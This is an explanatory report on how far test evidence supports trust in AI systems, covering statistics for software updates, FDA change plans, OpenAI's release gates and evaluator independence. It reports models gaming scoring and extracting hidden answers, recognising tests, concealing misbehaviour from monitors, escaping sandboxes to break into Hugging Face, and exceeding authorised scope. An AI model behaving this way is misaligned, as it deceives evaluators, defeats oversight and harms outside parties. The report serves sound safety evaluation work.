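Some models pass a test by exploiting how it is scored. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

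| How METR counts the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

If a model cheated on a run, counting the run as a failure can understate its ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving such runs out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't regard any of the three resulting figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals at software and research tasks, but it based that judgement on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

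Even in the lowest figure, a run counts as a success if the model exploited the scoring without anyone noticing. The result also depends partly on the wording of the instructions, which METR thinks can change how often a model cheats. Outside the test, a customer who asks for working software may get code that passes the checks but doesn't work.

### Tests that a model recognises

A model might also behave well because it can tell that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability, known as test recognition or evaluation awareness, by asking 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413 did) and which came from real use (333 did). The area under the curve ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model in the study did better than the same company's older ones.

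The numbers depend on the method used. In the transcripts of real use, which model had written the replies accounted for 11% of the variation in the ratings, although it should have made no difference. Questions that worked well on one model could work badly on another.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat the results as an upper limit on what a model would recognise unprompted, provided that it answers honestly. Models also mention being tested without being asked. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that stated recognition of tests rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and work by Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, in which similar reasoning emerged in OpenAI's o3 from training aimed only at capabilities. Such counts are minimums, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. *Evaluation Awareness in Language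 Models* (2026) examined the internal activations of six models, which are the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and found a pattern in each model that helped to separate test prompts from real ones.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently because they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that said they were being tested refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. Recognising the test may not have caused the refusals, because the most blatantly harmful requests may also look most like tests. The paper also cites better evidence of a causal link, from experiments in which researchers altered the models' internal representation of being tested and their compliance with harmful requests changed.

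*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that a reasoning model's statement that it is being tested has little effect on what it does. It also cites work by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently. A model with a high recognition score could therefore treat tests differently, but may not. Any difference could also make the model look worse. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave worse in a simulation because it sees that its actions have no consequences.

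Testing can still reveal failures if a model recognises only some of the tests. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never fails those, but fails 1% of the time otherwise. Of 500 tests, only about 50 would sample its ordinary behaviour, so its chance of passing all 500 would be 61%, compared with 0.7% if it recognised none. An evaluator could compensate by running ten times as many tests. At 99% recognition she would need a hundred times as many, and if the model recognised every test of a certain kind, no number of them would be enough.

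Evaluators disagree about how far models' ability to recognise tests has undermined their work. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment, a judgement of whether a model behaves as its developer intends, because the model seemed to recognise the tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, agrees that test results may be weak evidence of how models behave in other settings, but he sees fairly strong evidence that current systems don't game their tasks to pursue goals beyond the task at hand. Cheating to pass today's test makes a model harder to measure, but it is much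 less alarming than behaving well for months to gain wider access.

### Tests that a hidden fault would fail

A remedy helps to the extent that software with a hidden fault is less likely than reliable software to pass the new test. Suppose 500 passes have left the physicist 94.0% confident that the software is reliable, and she then finds a test that reliable software always passes and software with the hidden fault passes one time in five. A single pass on this test raises her confidence to 98.6%, which no number of passes on the old tests could have done. If software with the hidden fault would pass nine times in ten, a single pass would raise her confidence only to 94.6%.

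Fresh, secret test items protect against leaks, because a model that has memorised old answers gains nothing from them on a new problem. OpenAI recommends tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, though it admits that such tasks take a lot of resources. New items help much less with the other hidden faults, because a model can still exploit the same bug or recognise the same setting if the items run in the same test environment.

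Evaluators use realistic settings to keep a model from recognizing that it is being tested. For example, OpenAI researchers proposed taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. But when Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine messages of a conversation and then rate their own versions, the ratings still depended on which model had taken part in the original conversation. Evaluators can check whether a setting is realistic enough by measuring again how well the model recognizes tests. If a model can't tell the new tests from real use even when asked, it is unlikely to treat them differently. Li and colleagues recommend publishing recognition scores next to safety results.

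A different kind of test can expose problems that repeating the same test would miss. The eclipse observations of 1919 showed the sun bending starlight by about as much as Einstein had predicted. In an exchange with the philosopher Chalmers, Mayo (2021) accepts that this result didn't favour Einstein's theory over other theories that predict the same law of gravity. Photographing more eclipses would not have distinguished between them. She recounts in *Severe Testing* how physicists ruled out rival explanations one at a time with separate tests. An evaluator can likewise follow a scored benchmark with a review of the code by experienced programmers, who may notice that a program passes its checks without doing what it was meant to do.

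Examining a model's internals could in principle reveal a fault that doesn't show in its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This is strong evidence that the method can work, but the researchers had created the fault and knew what to look for. A clean result on an unfamiliar model is good evidence only if the method was likely to find a fault that nobody had planted. Outside evaluators also usually lack the necessary access to commercial models.

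Monitoring the system in use is the most direct remedy, because a hidden fault by definition causes failures there. If software with such a fault would miss one live urgent case in 100, then 500 live cases without a miss would raise the physicist's confidence from 94.0% to above 99.9%, provided the staff would notice every miss. If they would notice only one in ten, her confidence would rise to just 96.3%. For the X-ray software, a silent trial can provide this evidence without exposing patients to the fault. An agent's mistakes show only when it acts, so its developer has to limit the harm in other ways, such as by starting with few users.

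Monitoring fails if the system can evade it, and METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. METR was still reassured that the faults were fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported them, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR partly credits OpenAI's monitoring of the model inside the company and its decision not to train on the model's written reasoning, since such training might have taught the model to hide its intentions.

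By the same reasoning, METR could become more worried if a later model showed far fewer faults. Fewer faults could mean that the model behaves better or that it has learned to evade the monitoring. METR says that evaluators can't distinguish the two through a conventional pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

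## Whether old evidence still holds after the system changes

Suppose the hospital finishes its two-year silent trial, and the X-ray software has flagged all 2,995 urgent cases. A week later the vendor releases version 2, retrained on newer images. The trial gave the hospital excellent evidence about version 1, which it is about to stop using. Version 2 is probably similar, so the trial is still some evidence about it. How strong that evidence is depends on what changed and what the evaluator knows about the change.

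### What makes it the same system

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, lets evaluators count past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical to those they are assessing. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, suggest that this is too strict. A small change can reduce reliability drastically but rarely does, so the old evidence is only a little less relevant, though it is difficult to quantify how much less.

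Few AI systems would keep a usable record under the strict rule, because so many things about them can change:

- The model changes when the vendor retrains it on newer images.
- The tools or instructions change when the hospital gives its follow-up agent access to the pharmacy system, or rewrites the agent's instructions on urgent referrals.
- The stored memory changes when the agent notes that one consultant often declines CT scans, and stops suggesting them for her patients.
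- The environment changes when the hospital buys a portable X-ray machine that takes blurrier pictures.
- The users change when new radiologists arrive who open flagged images at once and leave the rest until morning.

The vendor would announce the first of these changes but might never hear about the others. Pan and colleagues want measured results for the exact configuration in use. They say that whenever a model, prompt, tool or workflow changes, someone should document the change and retest the parts it affects.

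Configuration records can prompt a new test when people change a system on purpose, but an agent's memory can change every time someone uses it. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that keeps a shared operational picture up to date for a group of naval ships. When one officer relieves another, the agent passes on what the sensors observed and what it inferred, without marking which is which. The stored inferences affect what the agent does next, but they didn't exist when testers examined it. The navy could freeze the memory, but it would lose the continuity it wanted from the agent. Because nobody has altered the software, the configuration records still match the tested system, and nothing prompts a new test.

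The scenario is hypothetical, but some experimental evidence supports the mechanism. Richard and colleagues cite work by Dabas and colleagues, who compared agents that had memory with a control that had none and traced differences in behaviour to what the agents had stored.

### Reasons to think a new version is no worse

An evaluator who can't show that two versions are identical may still be able to argue that the new one is no worse. Salako and colleagues examine several grounds for such a claim, none of which gives certainty.

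| Reason to think the new situation is no worse | Why some doubt remains |
|---|---|
| Better staff, using better methods, built the new system to the same specification | A good process sometimes produces a bad system, and the old system may have been unusually good |
| Engineers fixed known defects | Fixes sometimes introduce new faults |
| Engineers added an independent safety monitor | Additional safety equipment occasionally makes failures more likely |
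| The tests contained more hard cases than real use does | Testers may have misjudged which cases are hard |
| The system is moving to an easier environment | It may be less reliable there for a reason nobody foresaw |

The evaluator therefore assigns the claim a probability, φ. For bug fixes, Salako and colleagues would limit φ according to how often fixes have reduced reliability in similar circumstances. If three of the vendor's last 60 updates made its software worse, the hospital could set φ at about 0.95.

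### 19 million miles, or 170 million

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much difference a given φ makes for self-driving cars. Their evaluator starts, as before, 90% confident that version A is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. Version A then drives 69 million miles without a fatality, after which she is 95% confident that it is no more dangerous than human drivers. The developer then replaces A with version B (the same calculation applies if A moves to a new city instead). She believes with probability φ that B is no worse than A.

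As in other conservative Bayesian calculations, she uses the least favourable prior that fits her beliefs. It has three possibilities:

- Both versions are 100 times safer than human drivers (probability φ − 0.1).
- Both versions are only just more dangerous than human drivers (0.1).
- Version A is almost perfect, and version B is only just more dangerous than human drivers (1 − φ).

Clean miles by either version are evidence against the second possibility. Only miles by B are evidence against the third, because an almost perfect A would have had a clean record anyway. If A has driven a miles and B has driven b, all without a fatality, the odds that B is safe enough are approximately

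(φ − 0.1) × (1 − e)^(a+b) / (0.1 × (1 − p)^(a+b) + (1 − φ) × (1 − p)^b)

where p is the human fatality rate and e is a hundredth of it. For 95% confidence she needs odds of 19 to 1.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Miles B needs after A's 69 million | Miles B would need if A had never driven |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 69 million |
| 99% | 19 million | 79 million |
| 80% | 177 million | 194 million |

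(Zhao and colleagues give the 177 million as "around 170 million", which they read from a graph. The last column comes from the same formula with a set to zero.)

A one-in-a-hundred doubt adds 19 million miles of testing. For the hospital, with corresponding beliefs, after 830 clean cases on version 1, version 2 would still need about 240 more at 99% confidence and about 2,190 more at 80%.

In the bottom row, version B needs far more driving than A needed from nothing, even though B has a favourable comparison and 69 million miles behind it. This is because the evaluator began 90% confident in A, but her stated beliefs justify only 70% confidence in B. If she discarded A's record and assessed B afresh from 70%, B would need 194 million miles, about 17 million more than with the record. B would need only 69 million if she began 90% confident in B itself. If she has direct grounds for that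 confidence, such as the same verified safety subsystem, she should state them. Zhao and colleagues recommend comparing the results with and without the old evidence, but warn that discarding knowledge may be unwise.

More driving by A helps only up to a point. With 99% confidence that B is no worse than A, B would have needed no further testing if A had driven about 93 million miles. With 80% confidence, B always needs at least 161 million miles, however far A drives, because A's miles can't reduce the 20% chance that B is worse. Once A passes about 360 million miles, B's requirement begins to rise, reaching 258 million if A has driven ten billion. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case. Such a long clean record favours an almost perfect A over one that is 100 times safer than human drivers, and the least favourable prior pairs the almost perfect A with a bad B. An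 evaluator who finds that pairing far-fetched has to state a belief that rules it out.

### From winter to summer

Conditions can change while the system stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. They object to the usual practice of reusing all the old evidence or discarding it, because full reuse may lead to overconfidence and discarding it wastes information that was expensive to collect.

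In their example, adverse conditions make up 14% of winter driving scenarios and 9% of summer ones, so they are 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. They also start with 80% confidence, for each season, that it fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. They want to claim that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, and no winter evidence, their confidence in that claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises it to about 89.9%. More winter evidence would not raise it further, because the limit depends on their starting beliefs. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

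The levelling off is more reliable than the exact figures. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues omit the proof, and the calculation for a single set of conditions gives 82.7% after 200 clean scenarios, not 84.4%. The 90% is a judgement, because they leave the rule for converting 14% and 9% into a probability to future work. The argument also works in only one direction, since an evaluator with clean results in summer could hardly claim that winter would be no worse.

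### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

All these calculations require the evaluator to know that something has changed and roughly what. Richard and colleagues doubt that this holds for agents. They extracted their 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly by American, British and NATO defence bodies, and worked out what testers must assume about a system when using each one. The table lists all eight assumptions.

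| What testers assume | Why an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can divide behaviour into classes and test a sample from each | It puts together new sequences of actions as it works |
| They can specify the inputs in advance | It chooses which sources to consult |
| They know every tool and system it connects to | It may gain new tools or other agents after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | A small difference at one step affects all the later ones |
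| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes without anyone declaring it |
| The objective stays fixed | It reorders its priorities as circumstances change |
| Components behave as they did in separate tests | Each agent may have to work from text that another agent wrote |
| A human operator can step in | It may act too fast, or do too many things at once, for one person to follow |

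Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which the seventh assumption failed. An attacker who combined two models got unsafe outputs 43% of the time, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. Most of the table has weaker support, because Richard and colleagues inferred it from descriptions of agents and test methods. They acknowledge that classified programmes may already have dealt with some of the gaps. The table is best read as a list of places where an evaluator needs an argument.

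They conclude that the documented methods can't support a broad claim about how a whole agent system will behave. They think that testers could recover four narrower kinds of claim as the methods mature. For the hospital's follow-up agent, these might be:

- The agent arranges scans and appointments for adult chest patients, and the hospital trusts it with nothing else.
- Evaluators have checked the steps it took, as well as whether it booked the right appointment.
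- A separate program blocks any drug order that a doctor has not approved.
- When the agent repeats the same task, its success rate stays within a stated range.

The third claim should hold up best when the model is updated, because the blocking program works the same way whatever the model proposes. But few of the hospital's aims are precise enough to turn into such a rule. The second claim is harder to keep up to date, because reading every step takes experts a long time. Developers can have another model read the steps instead, but these model judges are easy to mislead. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, rewriting an agent's reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%.

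### Evidence that expires

Some evidence about an agent can come only from its use, so Richard and colleagues treat the decision to deploy one as ongoing. To handle the uncertainty that remains, they propose defining the conditions under which evidence expires and making someone, identified by name or office, responsible for that uncertainty.

They don't supply a template, but the hospital could write one in a few lines. The silent trial's result applies to version 1 at its present settings. It expires after twelve months, when the vendor changes the model, or when bedside images exceed 5% of urgent cases, whichever comes first. The head of radiology checks these conditions every month and stops the software from reordering the list if one has been met and there is no new evidence. If no one is assigned to check, bedside images could reach 20% of urgent cases before anyone notices that they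 have passed the limit.

To detect undeclared changes, evaluators need a condition based on the system's behaviour. Richard and colleagues describe one method, which is to keep a frozen copy of the system as approved, including its starting memory, and replay a sample of live inputs through it. Differences between the copy and the live system may then reveal the effect of what the live system has accumulated. An agent's behaviour also varies from run to run, so evaluators first have to measure how much variation is normal. If the frozen copy completes 94% of tasks and the live agent 90%, the hospital would need to run about 720 tasks on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

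Monitoring software that keeps updating its own baseline can miss a slow decline, so Richard and colleagues advise pairing it with a fixed reference. They don't know how large a difference should prompt a new test, a return to the old version or withdrawal, and they call this the main unresolved issue.

### Updates that a regulator approves in advance

When makers of medical AI apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a device, they can include a plan for future updates, called a predetermined change control plan. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists what the plan should contain: the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it covers without a new application for each, according to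 Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), also explains when a modification still needs a new application.

A plan for the X-ray software might allow the vendor to retrain the model on images from new machines, as long as each version flags all of 2,995 urgent cases it has never seen. The plan would not cover using the software on children.

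Such a plan sets the test and the pass mark before anyone has seen the results, which makes it harder to keep changing the criteria until a version passes. But the regulator is approving a method before it has produced any evidence, so a weak test in the plan weakens the approval of every later version. The plan should also require the vendor to report every version that fails, so that the regulator can account for repeated attempts.

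Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports similar guidance from an international forum of device regulators that aims to harmonise the rules for software.

A change control plan works best when the maker decides what changes and when. A company that builds a diagnostic assistant on another company's language model may not have that control. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency asks how its expectations should apply to makers in this position, and suggests that they may need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is also considering whether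 to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. The discussion paper is not policy, and the FDA is taking comments until 19 October.

### Retesting every update, or inheriting approval

If the vendor released a new version each quarter and the hospital ran its full two-year silent trial on every one, the hospital would always be using software eight versions out of date. Some updates fix faults that make the system miss cases, so the delay would harm some patients.

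Alternatively, the hospital can extend the previous version's approval to each new version that seems about as good, but small losses can add up. Say version 1 misses 0.5 urgent cases per 1,000, and the hospital accepts any update that misses at most 10% more than the version before. After eight updates the software could be missing 1.07 per 1,000, which is over the limit, although every update passed its comparison. Uncertainty adds up too. If the hospital is 95% confident that each update is no worse than the last, and the doubts are independent, it can be only 60% confident that none of ten updates made the software worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that "no worse than before" is a common principle in regulation, including the FDA's test of "substantial equivalence", but that these frameworks don't specify how much weight to give that judgement alongside new evidence.

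The hospital can avoid most of this drift by comparing each update with the original target and with version 1, instead of with the version it replaces. It doesn't have to wait two years each time, because it already has 2,995 urgent images with known answers from the first trial, and running a new version on them takes hours. The vendor must never get the images or learn which ones its software missed, and the hospital has to keep adding recent cases to the set, because patients and machines change.

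How much to retest depends on the change. Retraining can alter the model's response to any image, so a retrained model should be tested on the whole set again. A new worklist layout doesn't change the miss rate, so the hospital only needs to check that radiologists still notice the flags. The hospital should run another silent trial before relying on the software with a new X-ray machine or in a new department.

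## Who decides that a frontier AI model may move to the next stage

Frontier AI models rarely have an outside judge like the hospital, which didn't build the X-ray software and can refuse to install it. The company that trains a model also designs most of the tests, sets the pass mark and decides whether the model has met it. Technology companies have called for independent assessments, but they still do much of the testing themselves, as Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

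OpenAI is a useful example because it has published its rules and because, in autumn 2026, it released one model and held back the next.

### What OpenAI looks for at each gate

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by employees, and use by people outside the company. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. In the last stage, OpenAI may give a model to selected users first.

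| Stage | What limits harm | Evidence for going further |
|---|---|---|
| Training and research tests | Isolated computers with no live internet access, and monitoring | Tests of whether the model respects restrictions, and records of misbehaviour during training |
| Use by employees | Monitoring of all work in which the model uses tools | Tests of dangerous abilities, attempts to defeat the safeguards, and behaviour on real work |
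| Limited outside access | Few users, or restricted functions | Problems that the users and the monitoring reveal |
| General release | Refusals, automatic blocking and monitoring | Monitoring records, which also help OpenAI design tests for later models |

The safeguards a model needs depend on how dangerous its abilities are. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", the higher level, OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

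OpenAI puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is below a threshold. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, a test result shows the least a model can do, because better tools may later draw more out of it. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as having crossed it. This is sensible when a false alarm causes a delay of some weeks and a missed danger could be a disaster. The framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident.

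The pass mark for the safeguards is much vaguer. The physicist can work out how many cases she needs from the hospital's limit of one miss in 1,000, but nobody can work out a number of tests from "sufficiently minimize". A committee that applies such a standard may well judge correctly, but an outsider can't tell which results would have made it say no.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outside experts can advise. OpenAI also writes down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion. These changes are much like the expiry conditions that Richard and colleagues propose.

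### Tests that reached other people's systems

Research should be the safest stage because nobody outside the company uses the model yet, but it is safe only while the containment holds.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and data. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* explains that Hugging Face hosted the answers to the test. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards, and the other was an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't learn of the break-in until a week later.

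The same week, OpenAI described an unreleased model built for long tasks that had published its test results online, although staff had told it to keep them private. OpenAI says the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, whereas earlier models had given up.

No earlier model had escaped the sandbox, but that was weak evidence that it was secure. Those models had stopped looking for a way out, so a sandbox with a hole in it would have held them just as well. Nobody had tested whether the sandbox could hold a more persistent model until one tried to get out.

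Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that this was like a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers. Tests run by outside companies can also harm third parties. Meta disclosed that summer that an independent testing company had misconfigured a test environment, and that one of Meta's models had hacked another organisation's system as a result.

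OpenAI rebuilt its research systems and now tests them continually by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. This is far better than waiting for an accident, although containing today's models is weaker evidence that the systems will contain the next one. On 28 August OpenAI restarted its largest training run under new controls. The Press Trust of India reported that about three weeks later an agent in a training run got past the internet restrictions and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other work with its most capable models.

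Monitoring, the second line of defence, takes time to work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. If the alert has the highest priority, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false before they are expected to pause the work. A model could therefore carry on for about an hour, which is as long as the earlier model needed to find its way out. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

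### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor all of Astra's work with tools.

By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark, but some of the answers might have leaked into its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra against a hardened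 browser and operating system, with similar results.

The evidence that Astra was dangerous is therefore good. OpenAI also needed evidence that its safeguards were adequate, and most of what it published compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cyber requests disguised to get past its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack surrounding systems instead of doing a very hard task | 56% of tests | None |
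| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal tasks | Baseline | About half as many |

The first result is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 would have an 83% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. OpenAI also has classifiers that look for misuse and staff who investigate accounts.

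OpenAI modelled the second test on the Hugging Face incident, so the result is good evidence that Astra is less likely to repeat that incident, but weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of tests, because a model that rarely attacks could easily get through a short series without attacking.

The third result is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misconduct in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to. If the share of misbehaviour that monitors catch halves, so does the number of flags, even if the model behaves no better. OpenAI points out that Astra evaded monitors in tests that pushed it to, and that the company's other evaluations show better behaviour. The second test also supports the claim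 of better behaviour, because it counted what the models tried to do.

A comparison with an older model may be more reliable than the rates themselves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better on a test also tended to do better in real use, although the rates in the two settings differed. But the decision to move a model to the next stage depends on how much risk remains. For example, a model that attempts half as many attacks as the older one but succeeds four times as often would do twice the damage.

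OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first announcing it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that selected organisations got it first and that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days. OpenAI limited the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to people who defend computer systems. It also warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

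### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In late September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back.

The decision also affects how much Astra's approval is worth. If a company never stops a model, nobody can tell whether its models pass because they are good or because its reviews are lenient. OpenAI's reviewers refused the release despite a planned date and competitive pressure to approve it. Outsiders still don't know how often GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped, or what rate would have been low enough for release.

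OpenAI has since published system cards, its reports on safety tests, for GPT-6.2. Readers should consider GPT-6.1's failure when judging GPT-6.2's pass, whether or not the new model is a repaired version of the old one, for the same reason that the hospital needs to know how many versions its vendor has submitted.

### Safety cases before more training

After the incidents, OpenAI began asking for evidence earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a model for good results. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practice and how to investigate incidents of model misbehavior.

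Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case of the kind that safety-critical industries have used, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that companies use safety cases to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. An aircraft type also stays much the same for decades, so its safety record stays relevant, whereas training is meant to change the model. The hospital's physicist can test version 1 before the hospital installs it, but a safety case for training has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet.

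A developer can partly get around this by stopping often to test the model, limiting how much it trains the model between tests, and arguing that the containment would hold even if the model got worse before the next one. OpenAI already tracks signs of misbehaviour during training to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. The developer's argument depends heavily on the containment, which failed in July.

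For now, OpenAI will have to rely on weaker arguments than it would like when it decides whether to continue training, whereas an aircraft manufacturer in that position would have to convince a regulator.

### What makes an evaluator independent

Evaluators from outside the developer could check these decisions. How independent they are depends on their access to the system, who funds them, whether they may publish what they find, and whether they can stop a release.

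An evaluator's access includes the time it has to test the model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to evaluate Astra in five business days, although it had to reduce the scope of its work, and NPR reports that it got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. An evaluator that ran 150 tests a day and saw no failures could support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 200 after four days, or below one in 1,000 after 20.

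METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. This was apparently the longest documented period for a recent model when miclchen compiled *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. But Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

Evaluators also need access to the version that will be released. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed that model's safeguards to fix a problem, and that Britain's AI Security Institute couldn't then verify the final configuration. OpenAI said its own tests had confirmed the fix, so the public had to rely on the company's word that it worked in the released version.

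Ties to AI companies can compromise an evaluator even if it charges them no fee. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it uses their products without paying for all the computing power. It acknowledges that this and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at the companies. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, thinks such ties are hard to avoid because so few people have the expertise.

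Publication is up to the parties. Some evaluators put full reports on their own websites, while others' findings appear only in the developer's system card, which may include little detail on how the evaluators reached them. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, describes transparency as "quite poor overall".

None of the evaluators in NPR's account can stop a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they should be.

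Evaluators who can see more for themselves can be less financially independent of the company they evaluate. In September Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like that of employees. They should see far more than SecureBio could in four days. But Accenture has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, so it could lose money by finding something serious. METR is freer to criticise Anthropic, though it sees less than Accenture's evaluators should.

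### The accord, state laws and waiting periods

On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and it gives outsiders a role in checking safety practices but not the final decision.

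Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies can verify their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, supports this approach because the companies hold much of the expertise and the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. The report also concludes that California needs a stronger evaluation system, because the power to verify claims is of little use without people who can do it.

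Rules about release come too late for earlier harm: employees may misuse a model, the model may act against their intentions, or thieves may steal it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) made this point more than a year before the Hugging Face incident. METR accepts that tests before release prevent many harms, but wants companies to test for dangerous abilities earlier and to forecast them before training.

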